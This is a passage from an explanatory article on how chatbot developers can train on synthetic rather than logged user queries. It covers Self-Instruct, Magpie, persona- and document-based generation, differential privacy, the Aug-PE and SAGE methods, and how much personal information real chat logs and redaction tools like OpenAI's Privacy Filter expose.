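2. **The similarity filter.** The program compares the new task with every task in the pool, using a score called ROUGE-L. If two tasks have *m* and *n* words, and the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order (gaps allowed) has *L* words, the score in its usual form is

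$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the pool contains "Write a letter asking a landlord to repair the heating." The new task has 15 words and this one has 10. They share six words in the same order, so the score is 12/25, or 0.48. The program keeps the new task because the score is below 0.7. Once that task is in the pool, a version of it with "hours" in place of "duties" would score 28/30, or 0.93, and the program would discard it.

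3. **The details.** The generator first decides whether the task is a classification task, with a small fixed set of answers. This one isn't, so it writes the input and then the answer. (For classification tasks it picks the answer first, because otherwise it tends to write inputs that all have the same answer.) Here the input is: "Name: Marta Lind. Job: stock clerk. Condition: epilepsy. Duty to change: driving between warehouses."

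4. **The answer.** "Dear Mr Hale, My doctor has told me that I have epilepsy, so I must stop driving for now. Could a colleague take over the runs between the warehouses? I can carry on with the rest of my work. Yours sincerely, Marta Lind."

The task and the details together form the query, and the letter is the answer the model learns to produce. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 tasks this way, then trained GPT-3 on them. The training worked even though many examples were flawed. A reviewer found only 54% of a sample valid in every part.

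The result resembles Dorota Wilk's request, though nobody read a log to get it. The people who wrote the seeds knew what they were for, but GPT-3 had learned from web pages and other text by people who didn't know how their writing would be used, and "Marta Lind" could in principle come from that text. The filter wouldn't catch this, because it checks for repeated wording and not for real people. Some seeds also call for personal details. Yan's *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* reproduces one, "Return the SSN number for the person", and a generator that writes a similar task has to supply a person and a number.

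The choice of generator matters as much as the seeds. Alpaca and Wang and colleagues' dataset started from the same 175 seeds, but customers' prompts may have reached Alpaca indirectly, through its generator's instruction training. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using a version of GPT-3 without instruction training.

### Magpie

Magpie generates queries without seeds. A chatbot receives each conversation as one text in which markers show who is speaking. One marker opens the user's turn, the user's message follows, and another marker opens the chatbot's turn. Fine-tuning trains the model on millions of texts in this format. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continued the text with a user's message, because that is what usually follows the marker. The program stopped the model at the end of the message, sent the message back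 as if a user had typed it, and recorded the model's answer.

Because the model's words are selected partly at random, each repetition can give a different query. A developer can also steer the topic or language with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation saying, for example, that the model is a maths assistant. Xu and colleagues made three million examples with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and one million with the 70-billion-parameter version. Over half of the queries in the second set are requests for information.

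With no seeds or source documents, real people's text can enter only through the generator's training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct on more than ten million unpublished examples, and only Meta can say whether they include logged queries. Xu and colleagues found that the method works even with models that were trained to produce only the answers in their fine-tuning data, not the queries. They suspect "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions", meaning that the model has learned what kinds of things people ask.

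That need not harm anyone, because a model can learn that people often want help with letters to their managers without retaining Wilk's letter. Xu and colleagues add that they want to create public data, not extract private data. But their method still works by prompting a model to produce what users say, and their intention does not determine whether a particular query is new or memorized.

### Personas

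Developers can also vary the queries by giving the generator a persona, which is a description of a person, and asking what that person would want from a chatbot. A model then answers the resulting query. "A payroll clerk at a haulage firm who has just learned that she has epilepsy" would probably produce a query close to Wilk's. "A retired beekeeper learning Portuguese" would produce a different one, so a long list of personas spreads the queries over many subjects.

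Lists of personas have become very long. Tencent AI Lab's Persona Hub has a billion personas, of which the lab has released 200,000. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) presents about a million invented buyers with some five million search queries in total. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records with up to 1,290 attributes each, of which one million have been released.

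How much real text gets in depends on where the personas come from:

- Duan and colleagues drew theirs at random and weighted them to match 25 sets of population statistics, most of them from bodies such as the UN and the World Bank. No individual's words go into such a persona.
- Tencent derived Persona Hub from web data, according to *Polypersona* (2025), so the descriptions may reflect what particular people wrote or what others wrote about them.
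- *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from social media posts and keeps the network of connections between the original accounts. Its creators released both.
- MatrAIx samples some records from statistical distributions and takes others from biographies, reviews, surveys and self-reports. Its creators mention consent only for the self-reports.

*DeepPersona* (2025) recommends synthetic profiles for studies that would otherwise face "data scarcity or privacy concerns". This is reasonable if the profiles come from statistics, but profiles based on someone's posts still raise privacy concerns, because a persona can describe only one person even without a name. Also publishing the network might make that person easier to find. The generator also always adds details from its own training data, because a two-line persona does not contain enough for a full request.

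### Documents

Document-grounded generation starts from a text, usually a web page. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early version, used human-written passages as answers and had a model write the instruction that each passage would answer. According to Yan, it used 3,200 opening exchanges from Open Assistant as seeds and 502,000 web passages. The model learns to reproduce the answers, which real people wrote, so a developer who says only that the queries are synthetic leaves out where the answers came from.

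*From Real to Synthetic* uses documents differently to build SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million queries. Its premise is that a real request comes from a person in a situation, so the generator should create the situation before the request. The first step is to make examples for the generator from the 29,000 real requests described earlier. For each request, a model picks out the key concepts, a program searches Google for them and keeps the top result, and the model describes an imaginary user who has read that page and has a motive for the request.

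The generator then works from new web pages, mostly from a large public collection called FineWeb. In *From Real to Synthetic*, the two steps are

$$(u', m') = \text{LLaMA}(P_g, d', \text{demo})$$

$$i' = \text{LLaMA}(P_i, d', u', m', \text{demos})$$

where *d′* is the new document, *u′* and *m′* are the invented user and motive, *i′* is the finished query, and *P* is the instruction for each step. The demonstrations are real requests with their imagined situations. A model scores each query against seven criteria, and the creators drop those that score below three, then keep the highest-scoring queries on each topic.

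In one example, the document is a research abstract about detecting several mutations at once in thyroid samples. The generator invents a medical researcher who wants to build a diagnostic tool for thyroid cancer. The query asks how to design the tool and takes its technical terms from the abstract, including the name of the laboratory technique.

Real text enters SynthQuestions through the demonstrations, the web documents and the generator's own training data. The demonstrations come from seven datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, so the generator's input includes logged queries at both steps. (SynthQuestions' creators also count UltraChat as a human dataset, so some of the "real" requests may have been written by ChatGPT.) A published abstract about thyroid samples exposes nobody, but if the web page were a patient's forum post, the same two steps could carry the diagnosis,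 treatment and town name into the query.

### How well the trained models perform

Privacy would be a weak argument for synthetic queries if they produced much worse chatbots. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on language tasks it had not seen and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. Training GPT-3 on its own synthetic data raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on what Wang and colleagues call "private user data".

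Later experiments compare datasets more directly by training the same base model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on each one. Xu and colleagues did this with several datasets, and the SynthQuestions paper reports the same experiment with its own. The scores are the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to those of a reference model. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions from real user interactions, and its scores here are corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult queries.

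| Training data | Who wrote the queries | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct, rerun with Llama 3 | A model | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| UltraChat | A model | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| ShareGPT | Users | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| WildChat | Users | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| SynthQuestions | A model | 1,000,000 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| Magpie, best version | A model | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
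| Meta's own data | Not published | Over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 |

Models trained on users' queries did better than those trained on older synthetic queries and worse than those trained on newer ones. This doesn't show that Magpie's queries are better than WildChat's, because the answers differ too. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters answered the queries in the best version of Magpie, while WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Magpie's models were also weaker at mathematics than Meta's. The one trained on the best version solved 48% of a set of school problems, about the same as WildChat's model, while Meta's solved 72%. Still, a developer can evidently train a capable chatbot without its own customers' logs, and a company that claims to need those logs has to address these results.

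### Two claims about a synthetic dataset

A developer who uses these methods carefully can claim that no logged query enters the dataset. Wang and colleagues can claim this because they know who wrote their seeds, and Ding and colleagues can because they generated every user turn with ChatGPT. A model wrote every finished query in SynthQuestions, but the dataset can't be said to have been made without logged queries. For a dataset made with Magpie, the claim holds for everything the developer supplied, but remains uncertain for the data Meta used to train the generator.

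A synthetic dataset can still contain private information, though people often assume it can't. Yan's list of synthetic methods includes Vicuna, which LMSYS trained on conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT, and instruction backtranslation, which uses other people's web pages as answers. Yet Yan writes that synthetic data "sidesteps privacy and copyright concerns" because it does not rely on user data.

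The stronger claim fails even for Self-Instruct. Researchers have extracted training text from both GPT-2 and ChatGPT, so if a real Marta Lind with epilepsy once wrote about it online, the generator might have put her in the dataset without anyone opening a log. A developer can check the weaker claim by going through its own seeds and documents. To check the stronger one, it would need to know what the generator learned in training and what it repeats, but a developer using another company's model usually can't see the training data.

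## The case for synthetic queries with a privacy guarantee

When a developer trains a chatbot on logged queries, contractors may read about Dorota Wilk's epilepsy, but invented queries may not include requests like hers. At Google Research, Yu and colleagues try to avoid both problems by fine-tuning a generator of synthetic queries on the logged ones under differential privacy. The generator learns what users in general ask but very little from any one query.

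*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey mostly from Google, points out that a developer who never consults real data may be unable to tell how much their synthetic data differs from it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record, such as Wilk's query. Call them *D* and *D′*. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

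$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

*S* can be any outcome that someone might worry about, such as the synthetic dataset containing a request from a payroll clerk with epilepsy. Including Wilk's query can raise the probability of that outcome to at most *e*^ε times what it would be without her query, plus a small allowance δ. *D* can be either the dataset with her query or the one without it, so the definition also limits how far her query can lower a probability.

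The allowance, δ, has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. Yu and colleagues trained on 180,000 queries and set δ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than a tenth of 1/180,000.

The main results are for ε = 2.91 and ε = 5.98, which allow probability ratios of about 18 and 395. Suppose the worrying outcome has a one-in-a-million chance without Wilk's query. With her query, the chance could rise to about 19 in a million at the lower ε and to 396 in a million, or roughly one in 2,500, at the higher ε.

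The ratio also limits what an attacker can infer. Suppose an attacker knows every other query in the dataset and considers it equally likely that Wilk's is in or out. For each value of ε, the table shows the greatest confidence the attacker could reach after seeing the output, ignoring δ, and how Ponomareva and colleagues rate that value.

| ε | Largest probability ratio | Greatest confidence, starting from 50% | Rating |
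| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | Strong |
| 2.91 | 18 | 95% | Reasonable |
| 5.98 | 395 | 99.7% | Reasonable |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | Reasonable, at the limit |

The 99.7% figure can still be called reasonable because it is a worst case, and real attackers know far less than the one in the definition. *Canaries in the Bank*, a September 2026 audit of a different method with the same kind of guarantee, reports that practical attacks fell well short of the theoretical limit, although the gap narrowed on datasets of highly random text. For ε between 1 and 10, Ponomareva and colleagues strongly encourage developers to clean the data first and to run such attacks on their own systems. Above 10, they consider the guarantee on its own "vacuous".

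Later use of the output can't weaken the guarantee, as long as no one goes back to the original records. Annotators can therefore read the synthetic queries, engineers can debug with them, and the company can train any number of models on them without using more of its privacy budget. If the company uses the real records again, the privacy losses from the two steps add up.

### How Yu and colleagues generate queries

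Yu and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M as a stand-in for a company's private logs. They took the first message of each English conversation and dropped conversations that a moderation tool had flagged or in which the dataset's creators had redacted a name. A company's raw logs would therefore contain more names than the filtered data. They also removed duplicates and thousands of requests that followed two templates about the chemical industry. This left about 200,000 queries, and they used 180,000 for training.

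The generator was the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA. In ordinary fine-tuning, a program computes a gradient for each query in a batch, meaning the change to the model's weights that would make that query more likely, and then moves the weights by the average. An unusual query can have a large gradient and leave a lasting trace. Private fine-tuning limits the trace by changing the average to

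$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where *gᵢ* is the gradient of query *i* and *B* is the batch size, here 4,096. The program shrinks any gradient longer than *C*, so that no query can pull the weights further than that, and then adds random noise to hide what any single query contributed. Yu and colleagues set *C* to 0.5 and σ to 0.81 for the weaker guarantee or 1.11 for the stronger one. They went through the data ten times.

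The cap on gradient size affects the length of the synthetic queries as well as privacy. Long queries tend to have larger gradients, so a low cap shrinks their gradients more, and the generator learns to write short queries. A high cap requires more noise, which also makes the generator worse. The value of 0.5 was a compromise between these two problems.

The researchers then used the generator to produce a million queries. The queries were plausible, but their mix of subjects was somewhat wrong, and more so under the stronger guarantee. The researchers used a vote to correct the mix.

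An embedding model turns each synthetic query into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program uses these lists to sort the million queries into 1,000 groups. Each real query then counts as one vote for the group whose centre is nearest. Wilk's query would presumably count towards a group of letters to employers. The groups receive 180 votes on average, and the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each total. This noise hides one person's vote but changes a typical total by only a few per cent.

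Finally, the program draws synthetic queries from each group in proportion to its noisy total. To build a set of 180,000, it takes one query per vote. If noise lowers a group's total from 450 votes to 443, the program picks 443 of the group's queries at random. A group with three votes may end up below zero and contribute nothing. In the experiment, the most popular group contained programming questions about Python, while the groups with the fewest votes had no recognisable theme. Resampling therefore also removes some of the generator's failures.

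More groups would describe users' interests in finer detail, but each would get fewer votes, so the noise would matter more. The vote weakened the privacy guarantee slightly, raising ε from 5.94 to 5.98, because the program releases the totals only once.

### How well the synthetic queries work

Yu and colleagues used MAUVE to measure how closely synthetic queries resemble real ones. The score rises towards 1 as two collections of text become more alike. One version clusters the embeddings of both collections and compares how many texts from each collection fall into each cluster. A synthetic dataset scores lower if it contains text that users rarely write or lacks text that they often write.

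The researchers also trained chatbots by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset of 180,000 query-answer pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers in place of human annotators. GPT-4 then compared how each chatbot and a baseline chatbot answered 800 unseen real queries. The baseline was trained on FLAN, a public collection that recasts older language-processing tasks as instructions.

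| Training queries | ε | MAUVE (embeddings) | Win rate against the FLAN chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN | No private data | 0.124 | 50% |
| Real | No guarantee | – | 68.9% |
| Real, with private training of the chatbot | 5.94 | – | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, without resampling | 5.94 | 0.912 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 2.91 | 0.967 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 5.98 | 0.975 | 67.8% |

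At ε = 5.98, the privacy guarantee lowered the win rate by about one percentage point. Using 300,000 synthetic queries instead of 180,000 raised the win rate to 68.1%. When GPT-4 compared the synthetic-data chatbots with the one trained on real queries, the synthetic-data chatbots won 48.0% and 49.1% of the time. The difference was larger on the AlpacaEval benchmark, which used another baseline. The chatbot trained on real queries scored 74.2% there, and the one trained on 180,000 synthetic queries scored 71.6%.

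Resampling mattered more than the choice of ε. The chatbot under the stronger guarantee with resampling did better than the one under the weaker guarantee without it. The gain in MAUVE slightly overstates the improvement, because resampling matches the numbers of real and synthetic queries in clusters of embeddings, and this version of MAUVE compares much the same thing. A version that counts single words rose only from 0.942 to 0.961. The win rates, which don't have this problem, rose by five points.

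Comparison with FLAN is a weak test of whether developers need real queries, because few of FLAN's tasks resemble what people type into a chatbot, as its MAUVE score confirms. The experiment included no dataset of invented chatbot requests, such as UltraChat, and Magpie and SynthQuestions came later. The experiment provides good evidence that privately generated queries can nearly replace real ones, but it does not show whether they are better than the best queries a model can invent without logs.

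Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison for training with a reward model. They used a small chatbot with 1.3 billion parameters, an existing reward model and 300,000 queries from each synthetic source. Throughout training, scores and win rates with private synthetic queries stayed close to those with real queries, while those with FLAN queries were lower. With both real and synthetic queries, the chatbot eventually got worse at following instructions even as its reward kept rising, because the reward model measures people's preferences imperfectly. This is a known problem with the training method and isn't caused by the source of the queries.

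#### Why private training on real queries did worse

A company could keep its real queries and apply clipping and noise when it trains the chatbot itself. When Yu and colleagues tried this, the win rate was only 60.7%, seven points below the result with synthetic queries at nearly the same ε. They suspect the gap arises because private training then has to protect the answers as well as the queries. An answer to Wilk's request repeats her private details, and answers are usually much longer than queries. With synthetic queries, the developer needs private training only once, on the short queries, and can then collect answers and train the chatbot in the ordinary way. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

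Private training of the chatbot would also do nothing about annotators, who would still read the real queries.

### What the guarantee leaves out

#### People who send many queries

The experiment treats each query as a separate record. If Wilk sends ten queries that mention her epilepsy, the guarantee for all ten together has an ε of 29.1 at the stronger setting, which allows a probability ratio of more than four trillion. Actual leakage would be far smaller, but a limit that high is useless as a guarantee. Regular chatbot users can easily send hundreds of queries.

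The remedy is to treat everything from one user as a single record. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this wherever possible and think that protecting single examples has limited meaning in most real applications. This approach requires a cap on each user's queries, similar to OpenAI's limit of 200 for InstructGPT, and either more noise or more users. The company also has to know which queries come from the same person. Otherwise, someone with separate work and home accounts would count as two people.

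#### Information that several people type in

Suppose Pellworth Freight tells its staff in confidence that a depot will close, and 300 of them ask a chatbot what this means for their jobs. No single query has much effect on the generator, but it learns about the closure from all of them together. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a similar case where many people paste the same secret document into a chatbot. Protecting whole users instead of single queries would not help in either case. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem for pasted text by keeping only the first query that contained any given run of ten words or word fragments, but this wouldn't filter out 300 queries that each describe the closure in different words.

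The same gap affects people mentioned in someone else's chat. If Wilk, her manager and a colleague in personnel each ask about her letter, her illness appears in three users' records. A company can attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients, and limit how much of each person's data it uses. A chatbot provider usually has no list of the people a query mentions.

For these reasons, Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers to remove names and numbers before training, even with a privacy guarantee. They prefer random but realistic replacements to placeholders, since a generator that learns from placeholders may produce worse text.

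#### What the generator already knew

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Yu and colleagues chose LLaMA partly because Meta had finished collecting its pretraining data before LMSYS-Chat-1M existed, so that data couldn't have included the queries. A newer model's pretraining data might well include them, because the dataset has been public since 2023. A company would have the same problem if it used its own chatbot as the generator after training it on users' conversations without privacy protection. The calculation would still give ε = 5.98, but Wilk's query could get into the output through the earlier training.

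#### The people who run the procedure

The company still has to store the real queries and fine-tune a model on them. Its engineers, a hacker or a court may have access to them. Ponomareva and colleagues think developers can treat the output as fully anonymous, given suitable parameters and audits. That would be a serious argument under the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity, although the Board has not endorsed any value of ε.

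Engineers can also misstate the privacy guarantee without noticing. The usual calculation of ε assumes that the program decides randomly and independently whether to include each record in a batch. Most software shuffles the data and works through it in order. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true ε can then be up to four times the reported one. Packing several short texts into one training example, a common way to save time, can also change what the guarantee protects.

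### Generating without training

Private fine-tuning requires access to the generator's weights, which the companies behind many of the strongest models don't provide. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative for images called Private Evolution, which only requires sending prompts to a model and reading the results. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text as Aug-PE.

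Aug-PE first has a model generate many texts, using only public knowledge about the private data. For chatbot requests, two of these might be "Write to my landlord about the heating" and "Tell my boss I can't work nights for health reasons". Each private text then counts as a vote for the candidate with the nearest embedding. Wilk's request would probably count towards the one about night work. The program adds noise to the totals and keeps the candidates with the highest results. The model then varies these by rephrasing them or filling in words that the program has blanked out, and the vote is repeated. If enough people have written requests like Wilk's, later candidates may be about changing someone's duties after a diagnosis.

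Wilk's text never enters a prompt, so the company that runs the model doesn't see it. It affects the result only through one noisy vote per round. Yu and colleagues also use votes, but for groups of texts instead of individual ones, which makes each total larger relative to the noise.

On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, Lin and colleagues needed only ε = 0.67 to reach an image quality that had required ε = 32 with the best earlier method. Their results on medical images of breast cancer were weaker because these looked little like the model's training images. A classifier trained on the synthetic images was 79.6% accurate at ε = 7.58, while the best private fine-tuning had achieved 91.1% at ε = 10.

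Xie and colleagues tested ε = 1, 2 and 4 on restaurant and business reviews, peer reviews of research papers, and medical abstracts. With generators from the GPT-2 family, Aug-PE did about as well as private fine-tuning, and sometimes better. It improved further with GPT-3.5, whose weights are not available for private fine-tuning. A record was a single image in the first study and a single text in the second, so the warning about people who contribute many records also applies here. A developer can fix this fairly easily by scaling down each user's votes so that they total one vote.

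For a chatbot company, private fine-tuning is probably still the better choice. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it for datasets of more than 10,000 records and prefer Private Evolution for fewer than 5,000 records or for ε below 1. They also point out that someone has to write the opening prompts for Private Evolution. Xie and colleagues knew what a restaurant review looks like, but it is harder to write good prompts for data that nobody is allowed to read. Private Evolution also can't find kinds of requests that the model never produces.

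Another approach, private inference, puts real texts into many parallel prompts and combines the model's predictions for each next word, adding noise. The privacy loss grows with every word generated. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 private texts yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each at ε = 10, far too few for an instruction dataset.

### Apple's and Google's uses

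Apple uses a method close to Private Evolution to help improve email summaries. It creates synthetic messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends only their embeddings to a small number of devices whose users have opted in. Each device compares the embeddings with its user's emails and reports the closest match through a noisy signal. If the tennis invitation is among the most frequent matches, Apple can write versions about football or another sport and send those out for another round.

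The company also studies what people request from Genmoji, which draws emoji from descriptions like "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". It asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and some of the replies are random. Apple says hundreds of people must use the same term before it becomes discoverable. This would hide a request as specific as Wilk's, but it would also hide it from a developer who wanted to train a chatbot on such requests. Apple states neither ε nor δ in its account of both methods, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the guarantee is.

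Google's best-documented uses also involve phones. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, researchers prompted a public model to write text like what people type on their phones. They also trained a very small language model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on users' devices under differential privacy, and used it to pick out and reweight the most realistic examples. The resulting data helped train language models that Google put into production. The privacy guarantee covers everything on one user's device, which is much better than covering only a single query. The survey describes values of ε up to 10 as common in production but doesn't link that figure to these models.

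Google has also begun to run private analysis inside sealed hardware that its own staff cannot look into. It has used this to find new words that people type on its keyboard and to count the topics of voice recordings. If the company could generate synthetic queries the same way, its engineers would no longer have access to the logs during generation. Ponomareva and colleagues treat this as a promising next step.

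None of these systems produces an instruction dataset for a general chatbot. Apple's emails and Google's typed text are shorter and more predictable than chatbot requests, which can run to several pages. Most research on private synthetic text deals with texts of no more than a few hundred tokens, and Yu and colleagues used only the opening message of each conversation.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

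Early attempts to make text private added noise to every word, which made the text much less useful, according to *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025). Recent methods instead add noise to a compact description of the data.

*ACTG-ARL* (2025) first learns the features of the private texts under differential privacy, then generates text to match chosen features. A developer could use this to generate more queries about employment law, for example, without going back to the logs. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) describes EPSVec, which works without changing the generator's weights. It measures how the model's internal activity differs between private texts and texts the model wrote itself, adds noise to that difference, and uses the result to steer the model as it writes. Generating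 more texts this way causes no further privacy loss.

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to collect users' logs. Each text stays on its owner's device, which computes an embedding and finds which cell of a large grid the embedding falls into. Two servers then count the users in each cell without seeing the texts and, for cells with enough users, compute a noisy average of the embeddings. A model turns each average back into text. In tests on four datasets, the results were about as useful as those of the best method that collects all the data in one place. The protection depends on the two servers not sharing what they know. It covers a whole user only because the design assumes each user has exactly one text, which is seldom true of chatbot users.

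Bao and colleagues also identify a weakness in the definition of differential privacy. It allows a generator to write something very close to a rare real text, as long as the generator would have been nearly as likely to do so without that text. A synthetic request from a payroll clerk with epilepsy might be a coincidence, but Wilk's colleagues could still think it was about her. The method therefore skips cells with few users, so that with high probability no output comes close to an uncommon text. This protects Wilk's reputation as well as her record, but it also leaves out unusual requests altogether.

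### Rewriting and abstraction without a guarantee

Many developers will find all this too complicated and ask a model to rewrite private records instead. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*, tested a careful version of this, called SAGE. They designed it for chatbots that look up documents before answering, not for instruction datasets, but it could also rewrite queries.

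In SAGE, one model lists the important attributes of a dataset, extracts them from each record and uses them to write a new record. A second model compares the new record with the original and flags anything that could identify a person. A third rewrites the record, and the last two steps repeat until the second model finds nothing else to flag. Wilk's request might become one from an office worker who needs to give up driving for medical reasons.

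Zeng and colleagues then used 250 prompts to try to extract private details from a chatbot that could look up the records. The table shows how many details they obtained from GPT-3.5.

| Records the chatbot could look up | Encyclopedia text with personal details from emails | Conversations between doctors and patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 167 | 75 |
| Simple paraphrases | 28 | 42 |
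| SAGE, before the privacy check | 3 | 12 |
| SAGE, complete | 0 | 0 |

Plain paraphrasing isn't enough. In one test with a different chatbot, it even increased the number of details from 7 to 17. The complete method did much better and kept the records about as useful as the originals. But those zeros apply only to the attacks that the researchers tried. Each rewritten record still comes from one real record, so anything the checking model misses ends up in the new dataset. Under differential privacy, the limit also holds for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and it doesn't depend on a model recognising what is private about Wilk's request.

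Developers can make synthetic text less dependent on individual records by generating it from patterns that many records share. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use its chatbot, uses a model to summarise conversations, then groups the summaries and describes each group. It also checks for private information. A developer could use these descriptions as seeds for synthetic queries. Bao and colleagues object that Clio provides no worst-case privacy guarantee and is vulnerable to attack.

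People can also do the abstracting. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of how much social media posts disclose about their writers. They collected 11,243 public posts from 318 accounts, and annotators noted general patterns in them, such as the kind of photo that reveals a neighbourhood. A model then used these patterns to invent 50 users with ten posts each. The researchers released only the invented material. People in a study rated the profiles as fairly realistic, at 3.5 to 3.9 out of 5.

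This probably protects the account holders well, since a pattern like "a delivery screenshot reveals the street" could come from thousands of people. The protection depends on annotators noticing when a pattern fits only one person. If a chatbot company used this method, annotators would have to read users' queries to find the patterns, which is the problem Yu and colleagues set out to solve.

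## What real conversations expose and what redaction leaves behind

Developers who train on users' conversations rely on redaction to make logged queries safe. Redaction can fail because the software misses a name, a problem that better software would reduce. It can also fail because the rest of the request still points to the person after the name is masked. A filter that looks only for identifiers can't prevent this, however accurate it becomes.

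### How much people disclose

Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial PII detector from Microsoft on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, at most one per IP address. WildChat's creators had already cleaned the data with a rule-based tool, which often misses personal details that aren't neatly formatted. The detector still flagged PII in more than 70% of the queries.

That figure overstates the privacy risk. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and many of the people may be characters in stories that users wanted written. The detector also mistook bits of code for web addresses. The rarer hits are more worrying. The researchers read the email, postal and IP addresses and found that nearly all were labelled correctly and many belonged to real people. Most of the strings labelled as international bank account numbers were access tokens for online services, which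 work much like passwords, and none were bank account numbers.

The detector found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People who want something translated or debugged usually paste in existing text, which may contain details about somebody else. One user pasted in a professor's recommendation letter for a student.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to look for sensitive topics that PII detectors don't cover, such as sexual preferences and drug use, and found them in almost 15% of queries. In a hand check, 87% of GPT-4's labels were correct on average. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, a request that contained nothing for the PII detector to flag.

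Some people may have used WildChat for requests they didn't want to make from their own accounts, which would raise these figures. But Yu and colleagues also found personal information when they searched about 12,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, even though the data had already been cleaned to remove it.

A newer study has complete histories. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate everything they had ever typed into ChatGPT, 1,242,109 messages in all. A model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, found personal information in 428,865 of them, or 34.5%. These are the largest categories, along with some that matter for redaction:

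| Category | Share of flagged messages |
| --- | --- |
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mood and personality | 11.6% |
| Location and movements | 11.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% |

The count is generous because the model was told to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them, unless they clearly say otherwise. A student who asks about bankruptcy for an essay might count as disclosing money trouble. The model also had to choose one category for each message, so it would probably have put Dorota Wilk's request under health or work, and her name would not have counted as an identifier. Even so, most of what these users disclosed was not the kind of information that name-masking software looks for.

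On average, 52.2% of a user's flagged messages came in the first half of their history, so users kept disclosing things at nearly the same rate throughout. A warning at sign-up would come long before most of these disclosures.

The 70% and the 34.5% are hard to compare, because the WildChat figure includes any name in a conversation, real or fictional, while Zaman and Garimella counted single messages and included facts about a user's life. Still, both studies are strong evidence that a large collection of logged queries contains a great deal of personal information.

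### How Privacy Filter works

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is the best-documented redaction model that a large chatbot company uses on its own users' text. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a version for anyone to download, with a model card describing its design and test results. It has 1.5 billion parameters, uses only 50 million of them at a time, and can run on a laptop. It looks for eight kinds of information:

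- names of private individuals, including usernames
- postal addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web and IP addresses that identify someone
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- passwords and other credentials

OpenAI first trained the model to continue text, as a chatbot does, then converted it to label text. The filter splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reads the text on both sides of each one. It then scores 33 possible labels for each token. One label means the token isn't private. The other 32 combine the eight categories with four positions: the beginning, inside or end of a private item, or a complete item in a single token.

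Take the start of Wilk's request, "I'm Dorota Wilk, I do payroll at Pellworth Freight", and suppose that each word is one token. "Dorota" should get the label for the beginning of a private name, "Wilk" the label for its end, and the rest the label for ordinary text. If the program chose the best label for each token separately, it might produce nonsense, such as the end of a name that never began. So it scores whole sequences of labels. In the standard form of this method, the score of a sequence *y* for *n* tokens is

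$$S(y) = a(y_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t(y_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{n} T(y_{t-1}, y_t) + b(y_n)$$

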